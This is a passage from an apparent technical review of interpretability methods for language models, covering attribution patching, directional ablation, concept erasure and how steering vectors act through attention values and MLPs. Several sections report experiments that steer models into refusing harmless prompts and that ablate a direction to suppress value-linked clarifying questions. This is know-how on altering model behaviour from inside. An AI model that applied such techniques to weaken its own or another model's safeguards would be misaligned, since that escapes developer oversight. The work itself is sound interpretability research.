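$$\mathrm{TE}_c = (o_c - o_c') \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{o_c} s_L\big(o_c' + t\,(o_c - o_c')\big)\, dt$$

In the small example, the gradient is 1 on half of the path and 0 on the other half, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives the correct change of 1. When only one component's output changes, the integral equals the true effect, but in practice researchers approximate the integral with a limited number of steps.

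*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared these estimates with activation patching. It measured the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. On a task like the one with Matthew and Robert, ten-step integrated gradients reduced the error in GPT-2 from 18% to 3%. On factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B, they reduced it only from 52% to 41%. The paper's own five-step method, which also accounts for curvature, also had a 41% error there, so too few steps may not be the main problem on those prompts.

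Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds, not to the patched component itself. The curvature of a neuron's own activation function had almost no correlation with the curvature that mattered (0.04). They propose a reliability score,

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\widehat{\mathrm{TE}}_c|}$$

where $\delta$ is the change in the component's output and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the measured score. It compares the largest term that attribution patching leaves out with the estimate itself. One head in layer 4 of GPT-2 ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which made its effect 4.4 times too small. Its score of 1.32 flagged the problem. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were really that bad.

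Patching is the easier way to test a component that already looks important. Activation patching takes one forward pass, while integrating separately for each head takes ten backward passes per head, and the curvature correction takes at least two. Integrated gradients save time only when they cover many components together. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review, describes such a method by Hanna and colleagues for the connections between components. *RelP* (2025) keeps computation low in another way, by replacing the gradients with coefficients from an older method of tracing a network's output back through its layers.

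Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimates to decide which components to patch first, then patching random groups of the remaining components to check that none with a large effect was missed. The estimates are for components changed one at a time, and *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) points out that even accurate estimates do not show that the selected components together reproduce the behaviour.

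### The carried-or-rebuilt test

Patching a component shows whether the score depends on it, but not whether its signal stayed in the stream or later layers wrote it again. To test this, the experimenter changes only the part of the stream that lies along the feature direction. Let $x_L$ be the stream at an early layer on the concept prompt and $y_L$ the stream at the same point on the neutral prompt. The swap is

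$$x_L' = x_L - (d \cdot x_L)\,d + (d \cdot y_L)\,d$$

and the persistence at a later layer $T$ is the proportion of the change that is still there:

$$p_T = \frac{d \cdot (x_T - x_T')}{d \cdot (x_L - x_L')}$$

A value near 1 suggests that the stream carried the signal, and a low value suggests that later layers rebuilt it. But the ordinary score at the later layer also matters. In the invented cases below, the concept prompt scores 4 at the early layer, and the swap reduces that score to 0.

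| What later layers do | Ordinary score at the later layer | Score after the swap | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the signal | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Carry it and add new signal | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Rebuild it | 4 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Erase it | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

With a fixed direction, persistence can fall only if later blocks change their outputs in a way that offsets the swap's effect. A block that adds the same amount in both runs leaves persistence at 1, even if it supplies much of the final score. Persistence is equally low whether later blocks erase the signal or rebuild it, but the ordinary score stays high only if they rebuild it.

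*From Edges to Depth* (Sanghavi, 2026) applies a version of this test to ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that processes an image as a sequence of small patches. The model has 12 layers and was trained only to classify images. Sanghavi trained a linear probe at each layer to predict how far away the surface in each patch was, then took 20 pairs of images with very different depths and swapped the part of their activations along the probe's direction at one layer. Sanghavi then measured how far the predictions of probes at later layers shifted towards the other image's depth.

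After a swap at layer 8, where the probe was most accurate, 76% of the effect remained at layer 9, 40% at layer 10 and 18% at layer 12. After a swap at layer 1, only 12% remained at layer 2 and 5% at layer 3. Sanghavi concludes that the model partly recomputes depth at each layer instead of just carrying it forward.

The decay is consistent with this, but it could have other causes. Each layer had its own probe, so the effect would also shrink if the depth direction rotated from layer to layer while the original signal stayed in the stream. It would also shrink if later layers added more depth signal along the same direction. The later probes would then predict the same distances with smaller weights, so a swap of fixed size would move their predictions less.

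The swap also left the other 767 dimensions of each patch's activation unchanged. If some of these held a second copy of the depth signal, a later probe could use that copy even if no layer had recomputed depth. When an experimenter changes only one token, later layers can also restore the original signal from other tokens, as they did at the markers in *Deneb-Vritra*.

Some decay comes from layers that counteract any disturbance. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) added a vector to a language model's residual stream and measured how much of the change still lay along that vector at later layers. The amount fell roughly exponentially. A probe direction that changes between layers cannot explain this, because the measurement used the same vector throughout. Layers may also respond differently to an added vector than to a signal the model wrote itself.

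Using one fixed direction at all layers rules out the first two of these explanations, and swapping at every token position rules out copying from unchanged tokens. Checking what the later blocks wrote in the ordinary run helps distinguish the rest. If a block's contribution along $d$ was negative and moves towards zero after the swap, the block was cancelling part of the signal and now cancels less. A positive contribution that grows is better evidence that the block is rewriting the signal. Ahmad and colleagues could partly predict how strongly a later unit responds by using the model's weights to compare what the early neuron writes with what the later unit reads (rank correlation 0.73).

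### Removing a direction at one layer or at all layers

Directional ablation at a single layer can fail for the same reasons. The next attention block can copy the signal from another token's earlier activations, or an MLP can recompute it from what remains. The behaviour may then hardly change, even if it depends on the feature.

Experimenters therefore often remove the direction everywhere. Batra and colleagues remove it from the output of every attention block, every MLP block and every layer, at all text tokens, so that it cannot enter the stream again.

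In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) removed one direction at all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The prompts were requests that mildly conflicted with values developers commonly train into models, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. The model had answered 42 of 100 such requests with a clarifying question instead of the requested text. The direction was the difference in mean activation between these 42 cases and the others, taken at layer 40 on the last prompt token. Jalal-Kamali derived it from half of the requests, tested it on the other half, and then swapped the halves.

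| Clarifying questions out of 50 | First split | Second split |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 21 | 23 |
| Layer-40 direction removed at all layers | 9 | 5 |
| Random direction removed at all layers | 19 | 23 |

Nearly all the changes were away from clarifying questions. In the first split, 14 responses stopped being clarifying questions and 2 became clarifying questions. In the second split, 18 stopped and none started. Removing the random direction changed the wording of at least 42 of the 50 responses in each split but had little effect on how many were clarifying questions.

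This is good evidence that much of the behaviour depends on the direction being available somewhere in the model, though some does not, since 9 and 5 clarifying questions remained. The experiment cannot show where the signal came from, because the result would be the same whether an early layer supplied all of it or many layers each supplied a little.

Removing the direction in separate tests up to layer 39, at layer 40 alone, and after layer 40 would help to separate these possibilities. If removal at layer 40 alone worked as well as removal everywhere, later layers would not be restoring much of the signal the behaviour depends on. If removal at layer 40 alone had no effect but removal from layer 40 onwards did, later layers would probably be writing the signal again. Finding the original source would still require removing the direction from one earlier block's output at a time and measuring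 the score at layer 40.

### When the concept survives the removal

Removing a direction removes one way of reading a concept, but there may be others. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) explains this with two coordinates. Let an activation be $h = (y, y)$, where $y$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 otherwise, and let the probe read the first coordinate. Removing the probe's direction leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new one can read $y$ from the second coordinate without loss. The model's performance collapses if its later layers use the first coordinate and doesn't change if they use the second. The concept is still present in both cases, so neither result shows whether the model needs it.

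As a check, Jiang trained a new probe on the activations after removing the direction. The experiments used small four-layer models on artificial tasks, such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested or whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Some were transformers and others had different architectures, such as Mamba. In 58 of 60 trained models, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. On the bracket task, the model lost close to a third of its accuracy when the direction was removed, but the new probe predicted the nesting depth as well as the original had.

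To remove the concept more completely, Jiang trained a probe, removed its direction, trained another on what was left, and continued until no linear probe did better than chance or the number of directions reached a set limit. Removing many directions can harm a model whatever they represent, so Jiang also removed random sets of the same size for comparison. On the odd-or-even task and a similar one about reordering three objects, removing a single direction had reduced the models' accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing the whole set eliminated 78% to 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of model and task, compared with at most 4% for random sets. The models therefore depended on the concept, although removing a single direction had not revealed this.

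The bracket task shows why the number of removed directions matters. The procedure reached its limit of 100 directions in an activation with only 128 dimensions, and removing 100 random directions eliminated 59% of the transformer's above-chance accuracy. With 32 directions, the loss was 83% for the probe's set and 4% for a random set. In two larger pretrained models, the odd-or-even task again depended on the removed directions, but a new probe's accuracy fell to chance in only 4 of 16 cases. Nonlinear traces of a concept could also survive the removal. Jiang says that this kind of removal does not locate where a model computes something.

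Removing one random direction can be a misleading control because, in a stream with thousands of dimensions, a random unit vector usually captures only a tiny part of the activation. In Llama-3.3-70B, with 8,192 dimensions, it accounts for about 0.012% of the stream's squared length on average. If removing the feature direction does more damage, this may be partly because more of the activation is removed. Jiang therefore also used energy-matched random directions, along which the activations' variation is within 20% of their variation along the probe's direction. Removing these reduced above-chance accuracy by at most 0.4% in all 32 cases, so the damage from removing the probe's direction was specific to that direction. Jalal-Kamali's random direction had the same length as the fitted one, but equal length does not ensure that removing either direction takes away the same amount of the activation.

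A control that removes random directions also needs an outcome other than the probe's own score. Sanghavi found that removing the depth direction increased the probe's error by 49% to 165%, while removing random directions had little effect at most layers. But the probe's output depends only on that one direction, and a random direction is almost perpendicular to it, so this difference would appear in nearly any model. Sanghavi acknowledges that the result does not show that the model uses depth to classify images.

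Jiang found a further problem in choosing the layer. On the bracket task, probes reached perfect accuracy at two to four consecutive layers in every architecture, so these layers tied for best. For the four-layer Mamba, layer 2 was selected in some training runs and layer 3 in others (counting from 0). Removing the direction reduced above-chance accuracy by 12% to 14% at layer 2 and did not reduce it at layer 3. Averaging these results would make the model look unstable, although the only difference was how the tie was broken. Jiang takes the earliest layer within half a percentage point of the highest accuracy. Measuring persistence and the ablation effect at all the tied layers would be more informative about origin.

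### What would justify each conclusion

The measurements below all use the same direction, prompts and token position. "Difference" means the difference in feature score between the concept and neutral prompts.

| Measurement | Computed here | Inherited | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference entering the finding layer | Near zero | Almost as large as the difference leaving it | Often large, and present at earlier layers |
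| Finding layer's blocks given their neutral outputs | Difference disappears | Difference barely changes | Difference falls if this layer does the rebuilding |
| Part along $d$ swapped at an earlier layer | Little to swap | Change persists to the finding layer | Change fades while the ordinary difference stays large |
| An early source given its neutral output | Difference may fall if the layer uses that source | Difference falls and stays lower | Difference falls at first, then recovers |

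A lower score after patching an early component doesn't prove that the layer inherited the feature, because a layer that computes a new feature also uses input from earlier layers. Calling the feature "inherited" also requires evidence that the early component's signal already lies along $d$ and persists. Calling it "rebuilt" requires evidence that later blocks write the signal again, not merely that they stop opposing it.

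"Computed here" needs a further check, because the concept may have entered the layer along another direction. If a newly trained probe can already separate the classes in the stream before the layer, the layer probably changed the form of the signal or copied it to $d$. The layer would then count as the origin of that direction, but not of the concept.

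## Finding which later components carry the steering effect

In a single forward pass on a fixed text, an added vector can change the model's predictions only through components after the injection point.

A steering vector injected at layer 12 leaves earlier layers unchanged while the text is fixed, but it can affect them indirectly once the model generates text freely. If the vector makes the model write "I" instead of "Sure", "I" becomes part of the input at the next step and changes the embedding and the activations in every early layer. Comparing two freely generated answers will therefore show real differences at layer 3, but they come from the changed text.

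### Separating the vector's effect from the text's effect

With teacher forcing, the experimenter feeds the steered and unsteered runs the same text, regardless of what each would have generated, and compares their predictions at every position. The activations before the injection layer should then match, so comparing them is a simple check that the code adds the vector in the right place.

The result depends on which text the model processes in the two runs. The invented figures below give the probability that an answer turns into a refusal, given how it began and whether the steering vector is present.

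| | Answer begins "Sure, here" | Answer begins "I cannot" |
|---|---|---|
| Without the vector | 1% | 90% |
| With the vector | 30% | 98% |

Free generation compares the top left cell with the bottom right one, a difference of 97 points. If the text is "I cannot" in both runs, the vector accounts for only 8 of these points and the text for 89. If the text is "Sure, here" in both, the vector accounts for 29 and the text for 68. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) therefore runs its analysis of steering towards refusal twice, once on the steered answers and once on the unsteered ones.

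A vector added after the last layer is the clearest case of steering that works through the generated text, because no block remains to process the vector. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained a vector at the output of a single layer, starting from zero and leaving the model's weights unchanged. They used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to maths problems. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vector after the last layer raised average accuracy on six maths benchmarks from 14.3% to 29.4%. Training all the weights raised it to 43.8%, so the vector achieved about half of that gain.

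All this vector can do directly is make some next tokens more likely and others less likely. The token it aligned with best was "To", with a cosine similarity of 0.37. On 1,000 problems, the largest increases in probability were also for "To", at the first position of the answer. Sinii and colleagues then removed the vector and simply added "To" to the end of each prompt. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, which they put at about 75% of the vector's gain. (With answers sampled at random from the model's probabilities, it is nearer 70%. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, 75% is about right.)

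Most of the improvement therefore came from one word. Once "To" was in the text, all of the model's layers, including the earliest, processed it, and the model produced better solutions without further steering. Comparing activations in freely generated answers would have shown changes throughout the model, although the vector acted only at its end.

The effect was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the last-layer vector raised accuracy from 11.7% to 14.7%. The vector aligned only slightly with its closest tokens, "final" (0.12) and "Step" (0.11). Adding "Step" to the prompt also improved accuracy, and did better than the vector with greedy decoding. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector disturbs later positions because the method adds it at every position, whereas the prefix affects only the start. But with greedy decoding the vector scored 21.6% and the unmodified model 21.5%,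 so the prefix needed only a small gain to do better than the vector.

### Four routes from the injection to the output

A vector injected earlier can affect the output directly, through the residual stream, or by changing what later blocks write.

| Route | What the vector changes | How to remove the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the output | The final stream, and so the logits | Subtract the vector after the last block |
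| Attention patterns | Queries and keys, and so where heads attend | Freeze the attention weights at their unsteered values |
| Attention values | What heads copy from the tokens they attend to | Freeze the values, or subtract the vector from the value inputs |
| MLPs | The input to the neurons | Freeze the MLP outputs, or subtract the vector from the MLP inputs |

Subtracting the steering vector from a block's input removes only the vector, so the block still receives everything that earlier steered blocks have added. Freezing the block removes the influence of both on its output. So if freezing one kind of component weakens steering more than subtracting the vector at another kind, that does not show that the frozen kind matters more.

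A third option is to bypass the component by injecting the vector after it instead of before it, so that everything later receives the vector but the component itself does not.

In free generation, freezing takes two passes for every new token. The experimenter first runs the model without steering on the text so far and stores the activations to freeze. The experimenter then runs the model with steering on the same text, substitutes the stored activations, and takes the next token from this pass. Since the input to both passes includes the text already generated with steering, freezing removes the vector's effect within a pass but not its effect through that text.

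### Bypassing parts of the last block

Sinii and colleagues studied vectors injected at the output of the second-to-last layer, which pass through only one more layer. These vectors worked better than the last-layer ones, reaching 36.9% in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 20.1% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. To measure what each part of the last layer contributes, they compared three injection points. The ordinary injection adds the vector before the last layer's attention block. The skip-attention test adds it between attention and the MLP, so it bypasses attention but still reaches the MLP. The skip-layer test adds it after the MLP, which leaves only the direct route to the output. The difference between the ordinary injection and skip-attention measures attention's contribution, and the difference between skip-attention and skip-layer measures the MLP's.

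In both models, skipping the whole layer reduced the vector's effect to about that of the last-layer vector. Skipping only attention preserved over half of the gain in Qwen and about 70% in Llama. The MLP therefore supplied a substantial part of the effect in both models, and attention supplied some of the rest.

To test how attention contributed to the effect, Sinii and colleagues added the vector to the input of one query, key or value projection at a time. In Qwen, adding it to the input of head 1's value projection closed the gap between skip-attention and the full effect. Adding it to any query or key projection, or to another head's value projection, made little difference, so the effect apparently didn't require changes in where the heads attended.

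In Llama, no single projection closed the gap. Sinii and colleagues then steered one whole head at a time, then all heads except one, but no individual head accounted for the gap. They conclude that several heads contribute together. Testing heads one at a time cannot show which ones, or whether they act through their attention patterns or their values.

Sinii and colleagues also trained new vectors on the stream between the last block's attention and its MLP. These scored 38.8% in Qwen and 19.9% in Llama, about as well as the original vectors or slightly better. This shows that a vector does not need to pass through attention to work this well. They take it as evidence that the original vectors largely bypass attention, but training can build whatever the heads would have added into the new vector. The original vectors did use attention, since they performed worse when they skipped it.

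The changes in token probabilities hint at what the MLP route does. With the vector added after attention, Qwen was again more likely to begin with "To". It also favoured line breaks, the markers that begin Python comments, and "calculations" where it would otherwise have written "solution". Sinii and colleagues suggest that this may keep the model from ending its reasoning too early, but they did not test these substitutions individually, as they had with "To".

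### What a head adds through its values

The result for head 1 occurs because a head's attention weights sum to 1. If the same vector is present at every token, the head copies the whole vector regardless of which tokens it attends to. Sinii and colleagues derived this without normalisation, and Cheng and colleagues extended the derivation to include RMSNorm.

Let $h_j$ be the unsteered stream at token $j$, $\alpha$ the steering strength, $\gamma$ the learned constants of the normalisation, and $r_j$ the root mean square of the steered stream $h_j + \alpha s$. The value that head $h$ reads from token $j$ comes from

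$$\mathrm{Norm}(h_j + \alpha s) = \frac{\gamma \odot h_j}{r_j} + \alpha\,\frac{\gamma \odot s}{r_j}$$

The head multiplies this by its value matrix $W_{V,h}$ and its output matrix $W_{O,h}$, then takes the sum over tokens, weighted by its attention $A_h(t,j)$. Its output at position $t$ is therefore

$$\sum_j \frac{A_h(t,j)}{r_j}\, W_{O,h} W_{V,h}\,(\gamma \odot h_j) \;+\; \alpha\, c_h(t)\, v_h$$

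$$v_h = W_{O,h} W_{V,h}\,(\gamma \odot s), \qquad c_h(t) = \sum_j \frac{A_h(t,j)}{r_j}$$

Cheng and colleagues call $v_h$ the steering value vector. It depends only on the model's weights and the injected vector, so it can be computed without running any text. The prompt and the attention pattern affect only the number $c_h(t)$. Suppose a head can attend to two tokens whose streams have root mean squares of 2 and 4. Then $c_h$ is 0.5 if all attention goes to the first token, 0.25 if it all goes to the second, and 0.375 if it is evenly split. A change in attention can halve the added vector in this case, but it cannot change its direction. (In Gemma 2, which also normalises after attention, a second set of constants multiplies $v_h$.)

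Steering also changes the first sum in the head's output, which contains the original content. Adding $s$ usually increases the stream's norm, which raises $r_j$ and shrinks the head's copy of that content. The steering value vector is therefore only the part that the head adds because $s$ is present in its value input.

Sinii and colleagues left out the normalisation, but it can affect how well steering works. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, vectors trained at the outputs of layers 23 and 24 (counting from 0) raised accuracy only to about 21%, far less than vectors at neighbouring layers. When Sinii and colleagues injected the vector after the normalisation at the start of layer 25 instead of before it, they recovered most of the missing accuracy. A later component can therefore limit a steering effect as well as carry it, and in this case the limiting component was the normalisation, not the attention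 heads or the MLP.

The same kind of expansion shows why attention patterns may respond weakly. Without normalisation, the score that determines how much position $t$ attends to token $j$ becomes

$$(h_t + \alpha s)^\top W (h_j + \alpha s) = h_t^\top W h_j + \alpha\, s^\top W h_j + \alpha\, h_t^\top W s + \alpha^2 s^\top W s$$

where $W$ combines the head's query and key matrices. The head converts these scores into weights by comparing them across source tokens. The last two terms are the same for every source token, so they cancel, and only $\alpha\, s^\top W h_j$ can move attention from one token to another. In practice the cancellation is incomplete, because of normalisation and because Llama, Qwen and Gemma models rotate queries and keys according to their position. It also requires the vector to be present at every token. If an experimenter steers only some tokens, the last two terms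 differ between steered and unsteered tokens, and attention patterns could matter more.

### Whether an early injection becomes a later layer's vector

Vectors injected at different layers can produce similar behaviour. One explanation would be that the model carries an early vector forward until it becomes the vector that works best at a later layer. Sinii and colleagues tested this by running the same inputs with and without an injection at layer $i$ and taking the difference in the stream at a later layer $L$:

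$$\Delta_{L,i}(x) = x_L^{\text{steered at } i} - x_L^{\text{unsteered}}$$

They compared this shift with its average over the dataset, to see whether the injection changes every token in the same way. They also compared it with the steering vector trained at layer $L$. The table gives the average cosine similarities in Qwen2.5-Math-7B for a vector injected at layer 4.

| Layer where the shift is measured | Similarity to the average shift | Similarity to that layer's own vector |
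|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| 15 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| 25 | 0.32 | below 0.1 |
| 27 (last) | 0.61 | 0.13 |

The shift became less uniform as it passed through the model, as one would expect if each block responds differently on different tokens. It also quickly lost most of its resemblance to the vectors trained at later layers. A similarity of 0.13 is still well above the roughly 0.02 typical of random directions in a stream of this size, but an injection at layer 4 clearly does not turn into the vector for layer 15. In Llama, the similarity to later layers' vectors fell even faster. The shifts were least uniform in the middle layers and became more uniform again afterwards.

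Two vectors that point in different directions can have the same effect. In 2024, Jacob and Turner reported more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors that all made a model write code. To check for this, Sinii and colleagues trained two further vectors at each of layers 14 and 15 in Qwen, requiring each to be perpendicular to those already trained. Accuracy fell with each additional vector. This makes it less likely that the early injections had the same effect as the later vectors along a different direction, although the test covered only two layers. Comparing vectors from repeated training at the same layer would also help show how similar two vectors for the same mechanism usually are.

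The shifts did become similar at the end of the model. Sinii and colleagues compared the average shifts at the last layer of Qwen and found that those from any two earlier injection layers had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75. These shifts formed two groups, one from injections at layers 0 to 17 and one from layers 18 to 26. The vector trained at the last layer had a similarity of about 0.21 to the others. Injections at different earlier layers thus seem to have different effects at first but produce a similar change in the output, while the last-layer vector relies on a different change, mainly the word "To".

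Test results for one injection layer therefore may not hold for another. By the time a vector injected at layer 4 reaches layer 15, it is quite different from the vector that training would produce for layer 15, so the components there may process it differently.

### Freezing attention during steered refusals

The bypass tests by Sinii and colleagues covered only the last block, but researchers usually steer from the middle of a model. Cheng and colleagues studied refusal vectors injected at layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 of Llama 3.2 3B and layer 20 of Qwen 3 8B. They computed difference-of-means vectors from harmful and harmless prompts and added them at every token of the prompt and the answer.

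On 100 harmless prompts, the models refused at most 1% of the time without steering and 97% to 100% of the time with the steering vector. Cheng and colleagues then repeated the steered runs while freezing or subtracting different parts of the effect.

| Intervention on the steered run | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 97% | 98% |
| Attention weights frozen | 97% | 86% | 93% |
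| Attention values frozen | 43% | 1% | 51% |
| Vector subtracted from value inputs | 65% | 11% | 81% |
| Vector subtracted from MLP inputs | 71% | 47% | 38% |

Freezing the attention weights at every layer reduced refusals by only 3, 11 and 5 percentage points, while freezing the values reduced them by 57, 96 and 47 points. The vector therefore induces refusal mainly by changing what heads copy, and the effect depends little on changes in where they attend.

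Attention patterns may still matter for refusal. The frozen heads still attended to other tokens and copied information from them, using the patterns they would have had without the vector. Those patterns could also still change with the text of the steered answer, because the unsteered pass that supplied them processed the same words, including an opening such as "I cannot".

Subtracting the vector from the value inputs removes the steering value vectors but leaves the changes made by earlier steered blocks. In Llama, the subtraction accounted for 86 of the 96 points lost by freezing the values. In Qwen, it accounted for only 17 of the 47 points, so most of the effect that the values carried there had first passed through other components.

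The two subtractions give the fairest comparison between attention values and MLPs because they remove effects of the same kind. On these prompts, each reduced the steering effect by an average of 46 points. The vector acted more through the values in Llama and more through the MLPs in Qwen, with little difference in Gemma. These reductions also overlap, since a later MLP may respond to what an attention head copied, so they are not separate shares of the total effect.

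Cheng and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a list, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This works for models that refuse in a few standard ways, but it would count a garbled answer as compliance. Some of the losses could therefore come from garbled answers rather than a return to normal ones, especially where the intervention gave a block an input it would never normally receive.

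### Mapping the connections that a vector uses

Freezing tests a whole class of components at once. To find individual connections, Cheng and colleagues adapted attribution patching to steered runs. They compared steered and unsteered runs on the same text, so that the vector was the only difference, and left out all connections before the injection layer.

At each position of the answer, they take the token that the steered run prefers and the one that the unsteered run prefers. The score $m$ is the difference between the two logits. Positions where both runs prefer the same token are left out. The estimated effect of a connection from component $u$ to component $v$ is

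$$\widehat{E}_{u \to v} = (o_u^{\text{steered}} - o_u^{\text{unsteered}}) \cdot \frac{1}{10} \sum_{i=1}^{10} \nabla_v\, m(\alpha_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{i - 0.5}{10}\,\alpha$$

where $o_u$ is the output of $u$ and $\nabla_v\, m(\alpha_i)$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the input of $v$ when the steering strength is $\alpha_i$. This is an integrated-gradients estimate in which the path runs from no steering to full steering. The next table shows where the strongest connections ended.

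| Receiving input | Gemma 2 2B (top 100) | Llama 3.2 3B (top 1,000) | Qwen 3 8B (top 1,500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLPs | 50.0% | 52.8% | 56.0% |
| Attention values | 16.0% | 31.9% | 24.0% |
| Final output | 34.0% | 7.8% | 14.2% |
| Queries and keys | 0.0% | 7.5% | 5.8% |

Queries and keys are the most numerous receivers (in Llama, 58% of all possible connections end at a query), but they received few of the strongest connections. This agrees with the freezing results, although the maps pool several sets of runs and do not come from the harmless prompts alone.

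About 8% to 11% of the connections were enough to reproduce 85% of the vector's effect. To measure this, Cheng and colleagues steered the model while holding all other connections at their unsteered values, and calculated

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(C)$ is the score with only the selected connections steered, $m(M)$ the score with all of them steered, and $m(\varnothing)$ the score with none. This is a direct test of the selected set, but it uses the logits on a fixed text. It does not show how often the model would still refuse when generating its own answer.

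In Gemma and Llama, Cheng and colleagues repeated the analysis with two more vectors trained by gradient descent, one to make the desired answers more likely and one to make them more likely relative to contrasting answers. The three vectors for each model had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, yet their effects relied on mostly the same connections. When a smaller set of connections for one vector was compared with a larger set for another, about 90% or more of the smaller set also appeared in the larger one. The connections selected for one vector also reproduced most of the effect of the others, while random sets twice as large reproduced less than 10%.

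One reason could be that later components respond to only a few dimensions of each vector. Cheng and colleagues zeroed the dimensions where a small increase would favour the steered answer least. In Gemma, the difference-of-means vector with 84% of its dimensions removed this way still induced refusal on 99.5% of 200 harmless prompts, compared with 12.5% when the same number were removed at random. About half of these prompts had also supplied the gradients used to choose the dimensions, so the test is not fully independent. The dimensions kept in the different vectors overlapped more than chance would predict.

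The steering value vectors also make some individual heads easier to interpret. Cheng and colleagues compared each $v_h$ with the output vectors of all tokens in the vocabulary to see which tokens it would make more likely. One trained steering vector in Gemma matched unrelated fragments such as "httphttps", but its value vector for one head in layer 16 matched "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety", and its value vector for a head in layer 22 matched "integrity" and "honesty". The full lists also contain many unrelated tokens, such as "DockStyle" in layer 16. The matches only suggest what a head contributes, and confirming this would require removing that head's value vector and measuring the change in refusals.

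All these results come from steering refusal at a single layer in each model, the one where the difference-of-means vector worked best. Cheng and colleagues note that other concepts may behave differently and that they did not examine the MLPs closely, even though these received at least half of the strongest connections in the table. They also added the vector at every token, the setup in which attention patterns are least likely to change.

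### Steering attribution graphs for a different behaviour

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the effect of steering vectors through MLP features in Gemma3-27B. The behaviour it studies, reporting an injected thought, has little to do with the vector's content. The researchers told the model that they might inject a thought, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. They then injected vectors for 500 concepts, such as bread or justice, at layer 37 of 62. The model reported an injected thought in about 39% of the steered runs and none of the unsteered ones.

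The direct route could explain why the model names bread when a bread vector is present near the output, but it does not easily explain why the model answers "yes", because hundreds of unrelated vectors have to lead to the same answer. Later components must turn these different vectors into a common response.

The researchers replaced the output of one later block at a time with its average unsteered output. Replacing the MLP in layer 45 had the largest effect, reducing detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. It was also the only component whose steered output clearly raised detection when copied into unsteered runs. Replacing any single attention layer changed little.

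This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that attention values matter for refusal, because the tests differ. Cheng and colleagues froze the values in all layers together, while the experiment on Gemma3-27B replaced one attention layer at a time. If several layers can supply the same signal, each may look unimportant when it is the only one replaced.

The researchers then split the total effect of the steering strength into contributions from individual features, using transcoders for the MLPs. In the graph for "Bread", the injected vector first activates features at layer 37, some related to food and others not tied to any concept. These feed into what the researchers call evidence carriers, features in the next layers that become more active as the steering gets stronger. The evidence carriers lead mainly to one feature in layer 45, a "gate" that favours the answer "No". The gate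 is most active without steering and becomes less active when the researchers add either the vector or its negative, so steering leads to "Yes" largely by suppressing a default "No".

Interventions support this order. When the researchers returned the evidence carriers to their unsteered values at the usual steering strength, the gate's activation roughly doubled. Returning the most important gate features to their unsteered values reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' steered values into unsteered runs raised detection to at most 25.1%, so the gates carry an important part of the effect but not all of it. The 200 features that most strongly favoured "Yes" had no such influence, even though they would rank near the top by direct contribution to the answer.

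The graph also depends on the vector. The researchers trained a separate vector to improve detection, and it raised the detection rate by about 75 percentage points on concepts outside the training set. In the graph for this vector, the gates were less important and features in late layers were more important.

The researchers count hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, each with a small effect, and the ones that matter differ between concepts. A graph with a few dozen nodes makes these carriers look more distinct than they are. Removing the highest-ranked carriers reduced detection only modestly. The evidence is therefore strongest for the layer-45 gate, where the paths from many concepts meet, and weaker for any particular path leading to it.

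## Comparing the layer that reads a feature best with the layer that steers best

Researchers often choose an injection layer by training a probe at every layer and steering where the probe is most accurate. This works only if a layer that is good for reading a feature is also good for changing it. But a probe may be accurate at the last layer, where no later block can process an added vector.

### How to run a layer sweep

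A layer sweep repeats one steering experiment at many layers. A fair sweep has six steps:

1. Divide the prompts into three sets, one for deriving directions, one for choosing layers and strengths, and one for the final result.
2. Derive a direction at each finding layer from the same texts and token positions, and measure how well it separates the two classes on new examples.
3. Inject each direction at each injection layer, always at the same token positions.
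4. Try several strengths, in a unit that is comparable across layers.
5. Measure both the target behaviour and the coherence of the text, and repeat the measurements with random directions of the same length.
6. Choose the best layer on the second set of prompts and report its effect on the third.

The third set is necessary because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. If a vector had no effect at any of 28 layers and the measurement errors were independent, the largest measured effect would still average about two standard errors above zero.

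Step 3 separates the layer where a direction is found from the layer where it is injected, but many sweeps change both together. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) derives a new direction at every layer and injects it at that same layer, as do Bajwa and Poesio. The invented figures below show what this can hide, using the percentage of answers that show a behaviour.

| Vector found at | Injected at layer 8 | Injected at layer 14 | Injected at layer 20 |
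|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 | 10% | 25% | 5% |
| Layer 14 | 30% | 45% | 10% |
| Layer 20 | 35% | 50% | 10% |

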